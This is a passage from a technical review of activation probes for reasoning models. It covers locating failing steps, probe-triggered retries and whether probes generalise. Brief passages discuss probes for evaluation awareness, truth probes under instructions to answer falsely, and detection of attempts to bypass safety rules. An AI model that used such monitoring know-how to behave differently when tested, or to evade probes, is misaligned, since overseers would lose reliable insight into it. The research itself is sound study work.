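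The researchers used one completed wrong trace per problem. For six layers, they added up each feature's activation over the trace and recorded whether the total was in the top 10% for that feature. They compressed these yes-or-no values to 256 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. Their baselines used the problem's text and difficulty, the trace's text and length, and the model's token probabilities.

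| AUROC for capability gaps against lost traces | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best baseline without activations | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Same method on ordinary activations | 0.580 | 0.646 |

The advantage over the best baseline was 0.049 for the 4B model and 0.055 for the 8B model, so only the larger model met the preset margin of 0.05. The uncertainty around both figures included that margin, so this isn't evidence of a real difference between the models. Removing problems with doubtful labels increased the advantages to 0.065 and 0.083, but mainly because the baselines got worse.

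This is the study's best evidence that activations reveal more about the kind of failure than the text does. The result may not depend on the transcoders' features specifically, because they supplied 40 to 64 times as many numbers as the ordinary activations, and the researchers didn't test a random expansion of the same size. With an AUROC of 0.72, it would also be risky to abandon a problem based on the classifier alone. The classifier works only after an answer is known to be wrong, and it wasn't trained to recognise near misses.

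### Locating the failing step

The failing step typically comes about three-quarters of the way through a trace. Subhnil and colleagues used this to build a baseline that predicts step f(L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number, where L is the number of steps and f is a fraction fitted on separate problems. With f = 0.75, it would choose step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step.

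They then trained a probe on 8,971 lost traces from the 4B model to identify the failing step, with access to activations from the whole completed trace. On 2,289 new lost traces, it was correct 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. None of the ten versions of the probe, trained with different settings and random starting points, beat the rule. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which was correct 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

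The 4B probes detected something beyond length. On about a third of the traces, either the probe or the rule was correct, but not both. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting (interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points under the other, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

Noisy labels may have hidden a stronger result. If the true chance of success after a step is 20%, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, which could make a recoverable trace look lost. The researchers labelled 815 of the lost traces twice, using different numbers of rollouts, and 84 of them were assigned a different kind of failure in the other labelling. They also read many activations from the wrong token. For about half the traces, they took the final step's reading from an earlier step. The error was at most 512 tokens, or little more than one short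 step, but it could still have lost useful information.

Rollouts can locate the step directly. A search that narrowed down the failing step found it within two steps for 80% of 818 lost traces, testing an average of 6.6 points in each. This figure isn't comparable with the probe's, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the right answer. With four to eight rollouts per point, the search would also need about 26 to 53 partial attempts per trace, and someone with that much compute might prefer to use it to generate fresh answers.

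Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, reported better results with a different target, the first step that is wrong in itself. They treated the activations at successive steps as a path and looked for a sudden departure from the path of correct reasoning. Their method beat several other detectors on data like its training data. However, the version that transferred well to new models and datasets required knowing which steps were correct, and the version without this information transferred poorly.

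An incorrect step also isn't always the one that makes a solution fail. A model can make a sign error and correct it two steps later, or take a valid step towards an approach it can't complete. Step-scoring probes such as ReProbe likewise don't necessarily identify the best place to restart.

For some tasks, software can find the first error without a probe or rollouts. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replayed the steps of 24,000 responses to search problems. Two types of step accounted for 57% of the opportunities for a first error but 92% of the 5,318 first errors. On such tasks, checking the error-prone types of step may be simpler than reading activations.

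### When the failing step depends on what comes next

A monitor that runs while the model is writing also can't always tell whether a step is the failing one, because that can depend on what the model writes next. Suppose the chance of success is well above 10% until step 4, then drops to 5%. In nine out of ten continuations the model never recovers, so step 4 is the failing step. In the tenth, it corrects its mistake and reaches a point with a 50% chance of success, so the failing step comes later, if there is one. The activations at the end of step 4 are the same in all ten, so no probe could use them to tell which kind of continuation will follow.

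Subhnil and colleagues proved more generally that a probe can recover V*_t exactly from the steps so far only if Var(V*_t | steps so far) = 0, meaning that every possible continuation of a wrong trace gives the same best reachable value. More training data or a better probe can't remove this limit. But the researchers didn't measure how much V* varies in practice, and the limit doesn't explain why their 4B probes failed, since those probes read completed traces.

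A live monitor could instead estimate V_t, the current chance of success, which doesn't depend on which continuation the model writes. The researchers tried this, also without success. For the 4B model, their probe's estimates were off by 0.123 on average, while predicting zero every time would have been off by 0.104.

### Changes across layers and tokens

Other researchers have looked for signs of successful reasoning in how activations change. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, proposed a score called StALT that needs no training. For each generated token t and layer l, it uses two distances:

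- the change from the previous token, T = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖
- the change from the previous layer, S = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

A softmax turns the S values at each token into weights that add up to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the T values, averaged over the trace. Suppose three layers have S values of 1, 2 and 4, which give weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If their T values are 3, 5 and 6, the token contributes about 5.8, most of it from the third layer. In practice the weight is even more concentrated in one layer. On MATH-500, using only the layer with the largest S at each token gave almost the same results as the full weighted sum in all five reasoning models.

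Correct traces tended to have higher scores in the Qwen3 models, especially on maths and science. The table compares StALT with a baseline that treats shorter traces as more likely to be correct.

| AUROC for correct answers | Qwen3-8B, StALT | Qwen3-8B, length | gpt-oss-20b, StALT | gpt-oss-20b, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
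| GPQA-Diamond | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

StALT predicted correctness at most slightly better than trace length did for Qwen3-8B, and worse than length on every benchmark for gpt-oss-20b. Furuya and Tanimura showed that StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length on MATH-500, so it isn't only a measure of length. But it could partly reflect problem difficulty, since the first quarter of the trace was enough for an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

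One of their experiments comes closer to the distinction between reasoning and recall. They trained Qwen3-4B on solutions to a set of maths problems and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell, which they interpreted as greater reliance on memorised patterns. But StALT also fell on GPQA-Diamond, whose solutions were not part of this training, so the training may have reduced the changes between tokens in general.

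Thinking mode produced conflicting results too. Turning it on raised both accuracy and StALT on maths problems, but on GPQA-Diamond it raised accuracy and lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that long stretches of factual recall diluted the average. StALT also gives only one number for a whole trace, so it can't be used to find where to restart.

### Wrong concepts and right recitations

All of these labels concern correctness, which is different from conceptual processing. A model can set up an equation from the meaning of a problem and then drop a minus sign. Its trace would fail at that step even though the processing was conceptual. Another model could recite a memorised solution and get every step right. The rollouts count any correct final answer as a success, even one reached by an invalid argument.

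Hegde tried a test that depends less on the final answer. It turns the calculations in a trace into a short program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. The model's original answer to the egg problem was wrong. With the price raised from $2 to $5, the same faulty plan would have given $205, but the model answered $450, so it wasn't following that plan when the number changed.

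The test covered 847 traces, of which 32% were correct. Among the traces that passed, 61% were correct. But 45.5% of the correct traces failed. In those cases, the model may have reached the right answer without a procedure it could reuse, or it may have made an ordinary mistake on the changed question, which is likely since it solves only 28% of the original problems at the first attempt.

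## Does retrying a step on an activation signal improve the answer?

A probe can be too inaccurate to find the failing step but still good enough to decide what to retry. It is useful only if the retries it triggers fix more answers than they spoil and do better than retrying steps at random. Several groups have built systems that act on a model's activations while it reasons, but few have compared them with random retries.

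### The retry loop and its arithmetic

A full retry system repeats five operations:

1. At the end of a reasoning step, it reads the model's activations and turns them into a score.
2. It compares the score with a threshold that its designers chose on separate problems.
3. If the score suggests a fault, it discards the step or returns to an earlier one.
4. It has the model generate again with something changed, such as the prompt, the random sampling or a steering vector. Without any change, a model that always picks the most likely token would write the same step again.
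5. After a fixed number of retries it moves on, because a false alarm could otherwise repeat forever.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 700 are right. The signal flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. A retry corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong.

| | Retry the flagged answers | Retry 320 at random | Retry all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers retried | 180 | 96 | 300 |
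| Right answers retried | 140 | 224 | 700 |
| Corrected | 72 | 38 | 120 |
| Spoiled | 14 | 22 | 70 |
| Net gain | 58 | 16 | 50 |

Random retries would gain 16 answers, so only 42 of the 58 are due to the signal. A fair test therefore needs a control that retries randomly chosen answers or steps with the same amount of computation. Retrying everything gains almost as much as using the signal but takes about three times as many retries, so in this example the signal mainly saves computation.

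The gain also depends on which errors the signal finds. Subhnil and colleagues distinguished three kinds of failure, and in the most common, the model had almost no chance of success from the start. If the flagged errors were harder than average and a retry corrected only 20% of them, the net gain would fall from 58 to 22, barely more than random retries achieve.

### Redoing one addition

In the experiment closest to this loop, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the result. In the later layers, their probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy, and the first digit of the correct answer about equally well.

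The later activations probably contain at least a noisy version of the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to write. If the probes had just read the two numbers and learned to add them, they would probably have predicted the result well at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Instead, they could predict it well only in much later layers.

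Sun and colleagues then trained a detector to predict whether the model's digit would be correct. Detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate on the addition steps in GSM8K word problems. When the detector flagged a step, the system added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the sum up to the equals sign. The model then regenerated the step with the rejected version still in the prompt.

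Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 200, and 178 of those were wrong. With the best message, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. A more forceful message corrected 16 and made one right step wrong.

The main results compare five messages but don't include a baseline of redoing randomly chosen steps. About half of the 685 steps were wrong, so 200 random steps would include about 100 errors, and the same correction rate would fix about 12. On that estimate, the detector accounts for 9 of the 21 corrections. If retries never make a correct step wrong, redoing every step would fix more errors than redoing only the steps the detector flagged, but 22 cases are too few to rule out a 10% chance that a retry does so. The correction rates count steps rather than final answers. A calculator could also check these sums without any activations.

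### Rolling back one token

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger gain. For each token Llama-3-8B generates, the system computes the cosine between layer 16's residual stream at that token and at the previous one. If the activation changed from (3, 4) to (−4, −3), for example, the cosine would be −0.96, almost a complete reversal. The system flags a likely error when the cosine is below −0.6 and the token probabilities estimated from that layer are widely spread.

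It then discards a single token, adds one of 142 small steering vectors to the activation and has the model choose the token again. To build these vectors, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 training problems and compared its activations on wrong answers with those at the same position in a correct solution.

| Accuracy | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.8% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
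| Telling the model to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Constant steering without detection | 29.0% | 80.5% | 1.7% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 36.2% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| Rollback with steering | 44.0% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

The gain of 15.2 points on MATH-500 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't appear to come from accurate detection. On 200 separate problems, the detector had a precision of 0.784, so the model would have failed about 78% of the problems the detector flagged. The model fails 71% of MATH-500 overall, so flagging problems at random would have been nearly as precise.

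Layer 14 predicted wrong answers better than layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.718 against 0.652. But when Gupta and Kumar moved the system to layer 14, accuracy fell to 29.2%, almost the same as with ordinary generation. They suggest that the steering vectors, built at layer 16, didn't work at layer 14. If so, the gain depends much more on the steering than on how well the system recognises errors. Applying the same vectors at random tokens would test this, but they didn't include that baseline.

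Longer answers could also explain the higher accuracy. An answer with rollback took 752 tokens, while an ordinary answer took about 254 (4,070 for sixteen). The system rolled back only 1.61 times per problem, one token at a time, so the repeated tokens can't account for the difference. If steering made the model write more, or if the two methods had different length limits, the extra text could have raised accuracy without correcting a particular error.

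### Choosing among several attempts

A system can also use the score to choose among several attempts instead of redoing a bad one. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters to estimate from a model's internal states whether each reasoning step is correct. They trained it on about 32,000 traces on maths problems, with the steps labelled by either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself. The paper gives the cost of labelling as $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

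They used the scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the model writes ten complete answers, or five on planning tasks, and the system keeps the one with the best score. In beam search, the system keeps five partial traces, samples five next steps for each, and continues with the best five of the 25 results. Neither method retries a step when its score is low.

In best-of-N selection, picking one of the answers at random is on average as accurate as a single attempt, so it serves as a control. For Qwen3-8B, this baseline accuracy was 59.8% over eight datasets covering maths, planning and general knowledge. Selecting answers with the best version of ReProbe raised accuracy to 62.8%. The best process reward models, which are separate language models trained to score written steps, reached 61.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%, so ReProbe achieved about a quarter of the possible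 gain.

ReProbe had a larger advantage over reward models with beam search. The best of its four versions scored 76.6% on seven of the datasets, against 71.6% for reward models, but the worst scored 70.0%. These results include no comparison with random selection.

The probe's advantage disappeared in a test with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where the model writes a free-form trace before its answer. Over five datasets, a single attempt was 52.8% accurate, while selecting with ReProbe and selecting by the model's own token probabilities each reached 60.6%. ReProbe did better than token probabilities on maths (68.4% against 64.2%) but worse on general knowledge (48.9% against 55.3%). The best reward model reached 63.0% overall.

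Ni and colleagues left such simple scores out of the selection tests on Qwen3-8B because the scores had been poor at identifying wrong steps. But the tie in thinking mode shows that a score can be poor at this and still select answers well, so the gain on Qwen3-8B may not require a probe either. ReProbe runs 2.6 to 25 times faster than reward models, although the language model still has to generate all the attempts.

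### Adding advice

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, use a probe to detect when a model's reasoning loops, drifts from the task or gets stuck. After every second step, the probe estimates the probability of degraded reasoning from Gemma 4 E4B's layer-28 activations, averaged over the last ten tokens. If the probability exceeds 0.55, the system adds guidance to the context. It doesn't discard anything, so this tests a prompt triggered by activations rather than a retry.

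The probe had very little training data. In the stronger of two sessions, it learned from 35 steps that Gemma itself had labelled, only ten of them degraded. Its cross-validated AUROC was 0.84 at the best of four layers. The main evaluation's session had three degraded steps out of 32, too few to calculate a cross-validated AUROC.

The main evaluation covered six tasks, each run three times per condition, and Gemma scored its own output. On average, the probe-triggered advice raised quality by 0.47 standard deviations. The effect was 2.04 on the liar paradox, −0.82 on another philosophical puzzle and zero on two tasks. Without the liar paradox, the average would be 0.16.

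In several experiments, quality was also similar to the baseline or better when the system never intervened, so random variation or biased scoring could explain much of the effect. Khan and Khan call the work a feasibility study and recommend such monitoring mainly for open-ended tasks. Their figures don't support that distinction well. They report an average effect of zero for the probe on structured tasks, but the two results they list are 0 and 0.73, which average 0.37.

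Reading the probe added no measurable computation, while asking Gemma to assess its own progress took about 11% of the running time. On two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, Khan and Khan tried only the self-assessment version. It intervened about once per run but didn't improve quality on any of the three tasks.

### What a retry needs besides a location

Even with a perfect detector, we would still need to know what to change. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this using search problems where software can identify the first error exactly. They took 767 failed responses from four Qwen3 models, restarted each just before its first error, and sampled four continuations from that point. Only 16.5% of the continuations succeeded.

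Supplying the correct next step raised this to 45.4%, and telling the model only whether the next state was new or already visited worked almost as well, at 44.5%. In these cases the model had picked the wrong one of two options, so a reliable error signal could have supplied the same hint by ruling out its first choice. Most reasoning steps have many alternatives, so knowing that one is wrong is much less help in deciding what to write instead.

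Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They had another model, GPT-6 Astra, locate the errors and write the repairs. On 389 errors that the models tended to repeat, resampling succeeded 6.2% of the time and repairing the step succeeded 11.1% of the time. Repair raised the success rate by 23 to 24 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, though this result comes from only 63 cases. On Humanity's Last Exam it raised the rate by 0.7 to 3.7 points, probably because the models went on to make other mistakes.

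Moving the restart point may not help much either. *FoE* (2026) examined traces in which a Qwen3 model writes one solution and then others. When the researchers cut off the first solution partway and resampled from there, the result was wrong less than 1% of the time. When they did the same with later solutions, the error rate was much higher, and it changed only slightly whether they cut after 10% or 80% of the solution. A retry that restarts inside a poor solution may therefore need a new approach, such as steering the model towards reasoning or recall, as Hong and colleagues did.

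### Revising without an outside trigger

Models sometimes abandon a tentative answer without a monitor triggering a retry. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, the researchers could read the answer it would have given after each pass. They ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions and repeated each question with the options in 25 different orders.

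In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three passes and then switched to another, which it kept. For example, it switched from "fish" to "echinoderm" on a question about how starfish are classified, even though the question stated that they aren't fish. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but they list only the three wrong options as abandoned answers, so chance is closer to a third.

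Cui and Ye measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning as well as wording, so the reversals may not be the shift from superficial matching to conceptual processing that they resemble. Only 52% of the reversals ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without, but these were different cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reversal itself helped. Their breakdown includes no case in which the model abandoned a right answer, and we can't calculate the net gain without knowing whether this never happened or they left such cases out. The finding still matters because an outside monitor that reacted to the first tentative answer could interrupt a correction the model was about to make.

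Models can also learn to backtrack in their written text. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first trained small Qwen3 models on correct solutions. They then let the models explore, used exact checkers to find the branches that failed, and trained the models to name the earlier step to return to. When a model names a step, the software deletes everything after it and can add a short note about why the branch failed.

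| Problems solved | Trained on correct solutions only | Also trained on failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, expert | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld, a block-stacking task | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The graph task practically requires backtracking, because the model sees only the exits from its current position and discovers dead ends later. In Blocksworld, backtracking helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 problems that only models with the second kind of training solved. Most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps the extra practice during exploration. More training on failed branches made the Sudoku models better at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the share of puzzles they solved.

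These gains are much larger than most gains from activation signals, but Beresnev and colleagues had exact checkers to label every failed branch. Most open-ended reasoning has no such checker. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes another text-based approach, giving an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state. The agent must state a concrete reason for going back, and it keeps a lesson from the failed attempt. It could use that reason to decide what to change on the next attempt, which a probe score doesn't indicate.

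### Retrying on surface continuation itself

The signals in these experiments indicate predicted errors, sudden changes in activations or a lack of progress. None of the experiments retries a step because the activations indicate surface continuation, and I found no other published test of such a trigger.

*Word Salad Chopper* (2025) comes closest to retrying a step on an activation signal. It applies a linear classifier to the activation at the blank line after each passage to detect when a reasoning model is repeating itself uselessly. When it does, the system cuts off the trace and prompts the model to continue. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.8% originally, 83.2% after the cut and 89.6% after the new continuation. On three other benchmarks, accuracy returned to within 0.1 points of the original. The method shortens the output but doesn't improve the answers.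 Comparing each passage with the earlier text would probably catch much of the same repetition.

A broader trigger that flags surface continuation, rather than errors, would often flag correct answers. Suppose it flags 100 recited answers, 80 of them correct. At the retry rates from the first example, the system would correct 8 wrong answers and spoil 8 right ones, for no net gain, even if every flag correctly identified surface continuation. Retrying might help only on altered versions of the problems, where recitation fails. Plain resampling would tend to produce the same recitation again, so the retry would probably have to reword the problem or ask for a derivation.

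## Do these readouts still work on new wording, topics and models?

A system that retries in response to an activation signal would receive questions unlike those its designers used to build the signal. The signal is useful only if it still works when the wording, subject or model changes.

Probes often fail to generalize because they have learned a shortcut, a property that accompanies the label in the training data but isn't the one the researchers meant to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A single sparse-autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature would probably be of little use on texts without that difference.

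### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A simple check is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe, which shows how high it can score through overfitting or a faulty test procedure alone. The check doesn't detect a probe that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote thousands of pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair copied the structure of the same passage from an old book, but only one contained the concept. The probe for ambition was 92% accurate when it read the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B's final layer. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50% in every model. The researchers concluded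 that the probes weren't learning the concepts by themselves, but a classifier that only counted words would also have fallen to 50%.

Shuffling is more informative when examples are scarce, as in a 2026 experiment on 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how much each majority opinion relied on five principles, such as free expression and due process. Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then read the facts of each case, and a regression predicted the ratings from the activation at the last token. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a regression on 49 cases can easily fit noise. For the instruction-tuned models other than Qwen 2.5 32B, the regression did better on the real ratings than on shuffled ones more than 99% of the time. For the base models, which had no instruction tuning, it didn't do so consistently.

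This suggests that later training helps a model represent legal principles, but the prompt may have favoured the instruction-tuned models. The prompt ended by asking how the court should rule, and a model trained to answer questions may be more likely to gather the relevant information at the final token. The shuffled ratings also can't rule out that a model recalled the decision in a famous case, or that words such as "newspaper" in the facts were enough to identify the principle.

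Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different problem: a flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, an early language model.

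| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe in the table was almost as good at memorising random tags as at finding real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. A selective probe can still use a shortcut, because a simple probe may detect a prompt's length as easily as its meaning.

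*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for barely resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task always gives it the same random tag, so memorising words is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

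A control for reasoning traces must account for position as well as vocabulary. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a trace will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Similarly, a rule based on trace length did as well as the probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained to find failing steps. The 2026 study therefore used a control that shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

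### What the words give away

Abdelwahab and colleagues built an unusually clean text baseline by averaging the vectors that Llama-3-8B looks up for each token before its first layer runs. This average discards word order and context. A probe on it detected ambition with 87% accuracy, only five percentage points below the final-layer probe. Most of the final-layer probe's accuracy could therefore have come from which words occurred, even though the sentences were carefully matched for structure.

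Some concepts depend on particular words more than others. In *PoolBench* (2026), probes on three models easily detected a text's register and concepts with many characteristic words, but stayed near chance on the hardest grammatical concepts, where non-linear probes did no better.

Probes on activations can also do much better than classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that classify what capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged the aspect disguised by the wording 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for a classifier using short word sequences and another using sentence embeddings. The embeddings are a demanding baseline because they come from a separate trained network and capture some meaning.

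Even so, as with Nabi's word-only baseline, the advantage could come from a subtler property of the text or from related words that the model learned in training.

### Matched length and format

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single benchmark, and another probe also identified the benchmark with 100% accuracy. The abduction questions differed in format as well, with two answer options instead of four.

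The researchers then used linear regression to remove whatever the benchmark, number of options and response length could predict in the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion goes too far, because each benchmark corresponded to exactly one kind of reasoning. Suppose one number in the activations averaged 5 for deduction and 1 for induction because the model really did reason differently. Predicting that number from the benchmark and subtracting the prediction would leave both averages at 0, so a linear probe would fail even though the difference was real. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they leave a fairer version, which would remove only the effects of option count and length, to future work. They do establish that a probe's perfect score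 on separate benchmarks is no evidence of separate kinds of reasoning.

Testing every combination of the two properties avoids this problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests. Devbunova matched the lengths of these two groups and added two more. One contained opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, to represent tests in a casual format. The other contained user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified each group as a test.

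| Prompts | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Casual user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the first probe's output, so the probe had learned structure rather than style.

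The second probe could no longer succeed by format, but it may have learned to recognise a dataset instead. All the casual test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, which was also used in the probe's training. Only tests on casual prompts from a new source would show whether the probe had learned anything more general.

### New wording

Rewording a text while keeping its meaning can reveal whether a probe has learned phrases instead of meanings. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the activations of ten models still separated true statements from false ones after changes in form, including typos, stray punctuation, "Yoda" word order, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

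With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell as the text became more unusual. The same happened on three harder datasets and across model families, though at very different rates. A line fitted to each model's results was almost flat for Gemma 3 4B (slope −0.07) and steepest for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53). The AUROC fell about as fast on questions the model could answer correctly in their original form. Translation lowered it more than the translated text's perplexity would suggest, and negation hardly affected the non-linear probe.

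Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset, so they didn't test whether an existing probe transfers. Their result is more worrying for monitoring than a failed transfer would be, because it suggests that the distinction itself became harder to read and that retraining wouldn't restore it. However, typos can destroy information, and people also judge garbled statements less reliably. The study didn't include natural paraphrases, which a monitor would usually have to handle.

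Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested an existing probe on new wording. The probe detects whether a moral question asks about a rule or about an action's effects. In training, the questions about rules began with phrases such as "Given the social rule that", and the questions about effects with phrases such as "Considering the outcomes". Shi wrote 32 test questions in different words.

| Classifier | Original templates | New wording |
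|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Learned weights for single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Learned weights for word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Activation probe | 100% | 59.4% |

Shi considers the probe's lead over the two learned text classifiers a sign that it encodes more than the templates' word statistics. But the probe's 59.4% accuracy is 19 correct out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The keyword list did better than the probe, partly because a reworded question still has to indicate whether it is about rules or effects. Even a probe that passes a paraphrase test may therefore be relying on cues that the old and new wordings share.

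### New datasets and new models

Training a probe on some datasets and testing it on others prevents it from relying on the peculiarities of one source. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) recommends this for truth probes. Researchers had trained and tested many of these probes on the same few datasets or similar ones.

However, a probe that relies on a shortcut shared by all the datasets will still pass this test. Shi trained the probe on three of four sources of moral scenarios and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each source. The probe was 90% to 100% accurate on three of the sources and 52% accurate on the other, where both kinds of question began with nearly the same words. Apparently the probe transferred only when it could use the wording of the templates. Shi reports an average accuracy of 96.7%, which leaves out the 52% result. Including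 it lowers the average to 85.4%.

Truth probes have a similar difficulty. When a model is told to answer honestly and does, the true answer is also the one the instruction calls for, so a probe could learn to detect either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only in that setting still identified the true answer in the middle layers when the model had to answer falsely, but their readings inverted in later layers. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts.

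A probe may also fail on another model, because that model may represent the property in a different direction. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes without labels from the new model and compared them with a words-only classifier trained on labelled text.

| AUROC | Words only | Transfer to Qwen-3B | Transfer to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
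| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

The transfer worked very well for sentiment, but in both models, counting words was better for detecting attempts to bypass safety rules. Nabi found that further training can also rotate a direction, although *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe can still work after such a rotation.

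### Sparse-autoencoder probes against simpler ones

Sparse autoencoders might generalise better, because each feature is supposed to represent a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, and compared these probes with five ordinary methods that read the activations directly.

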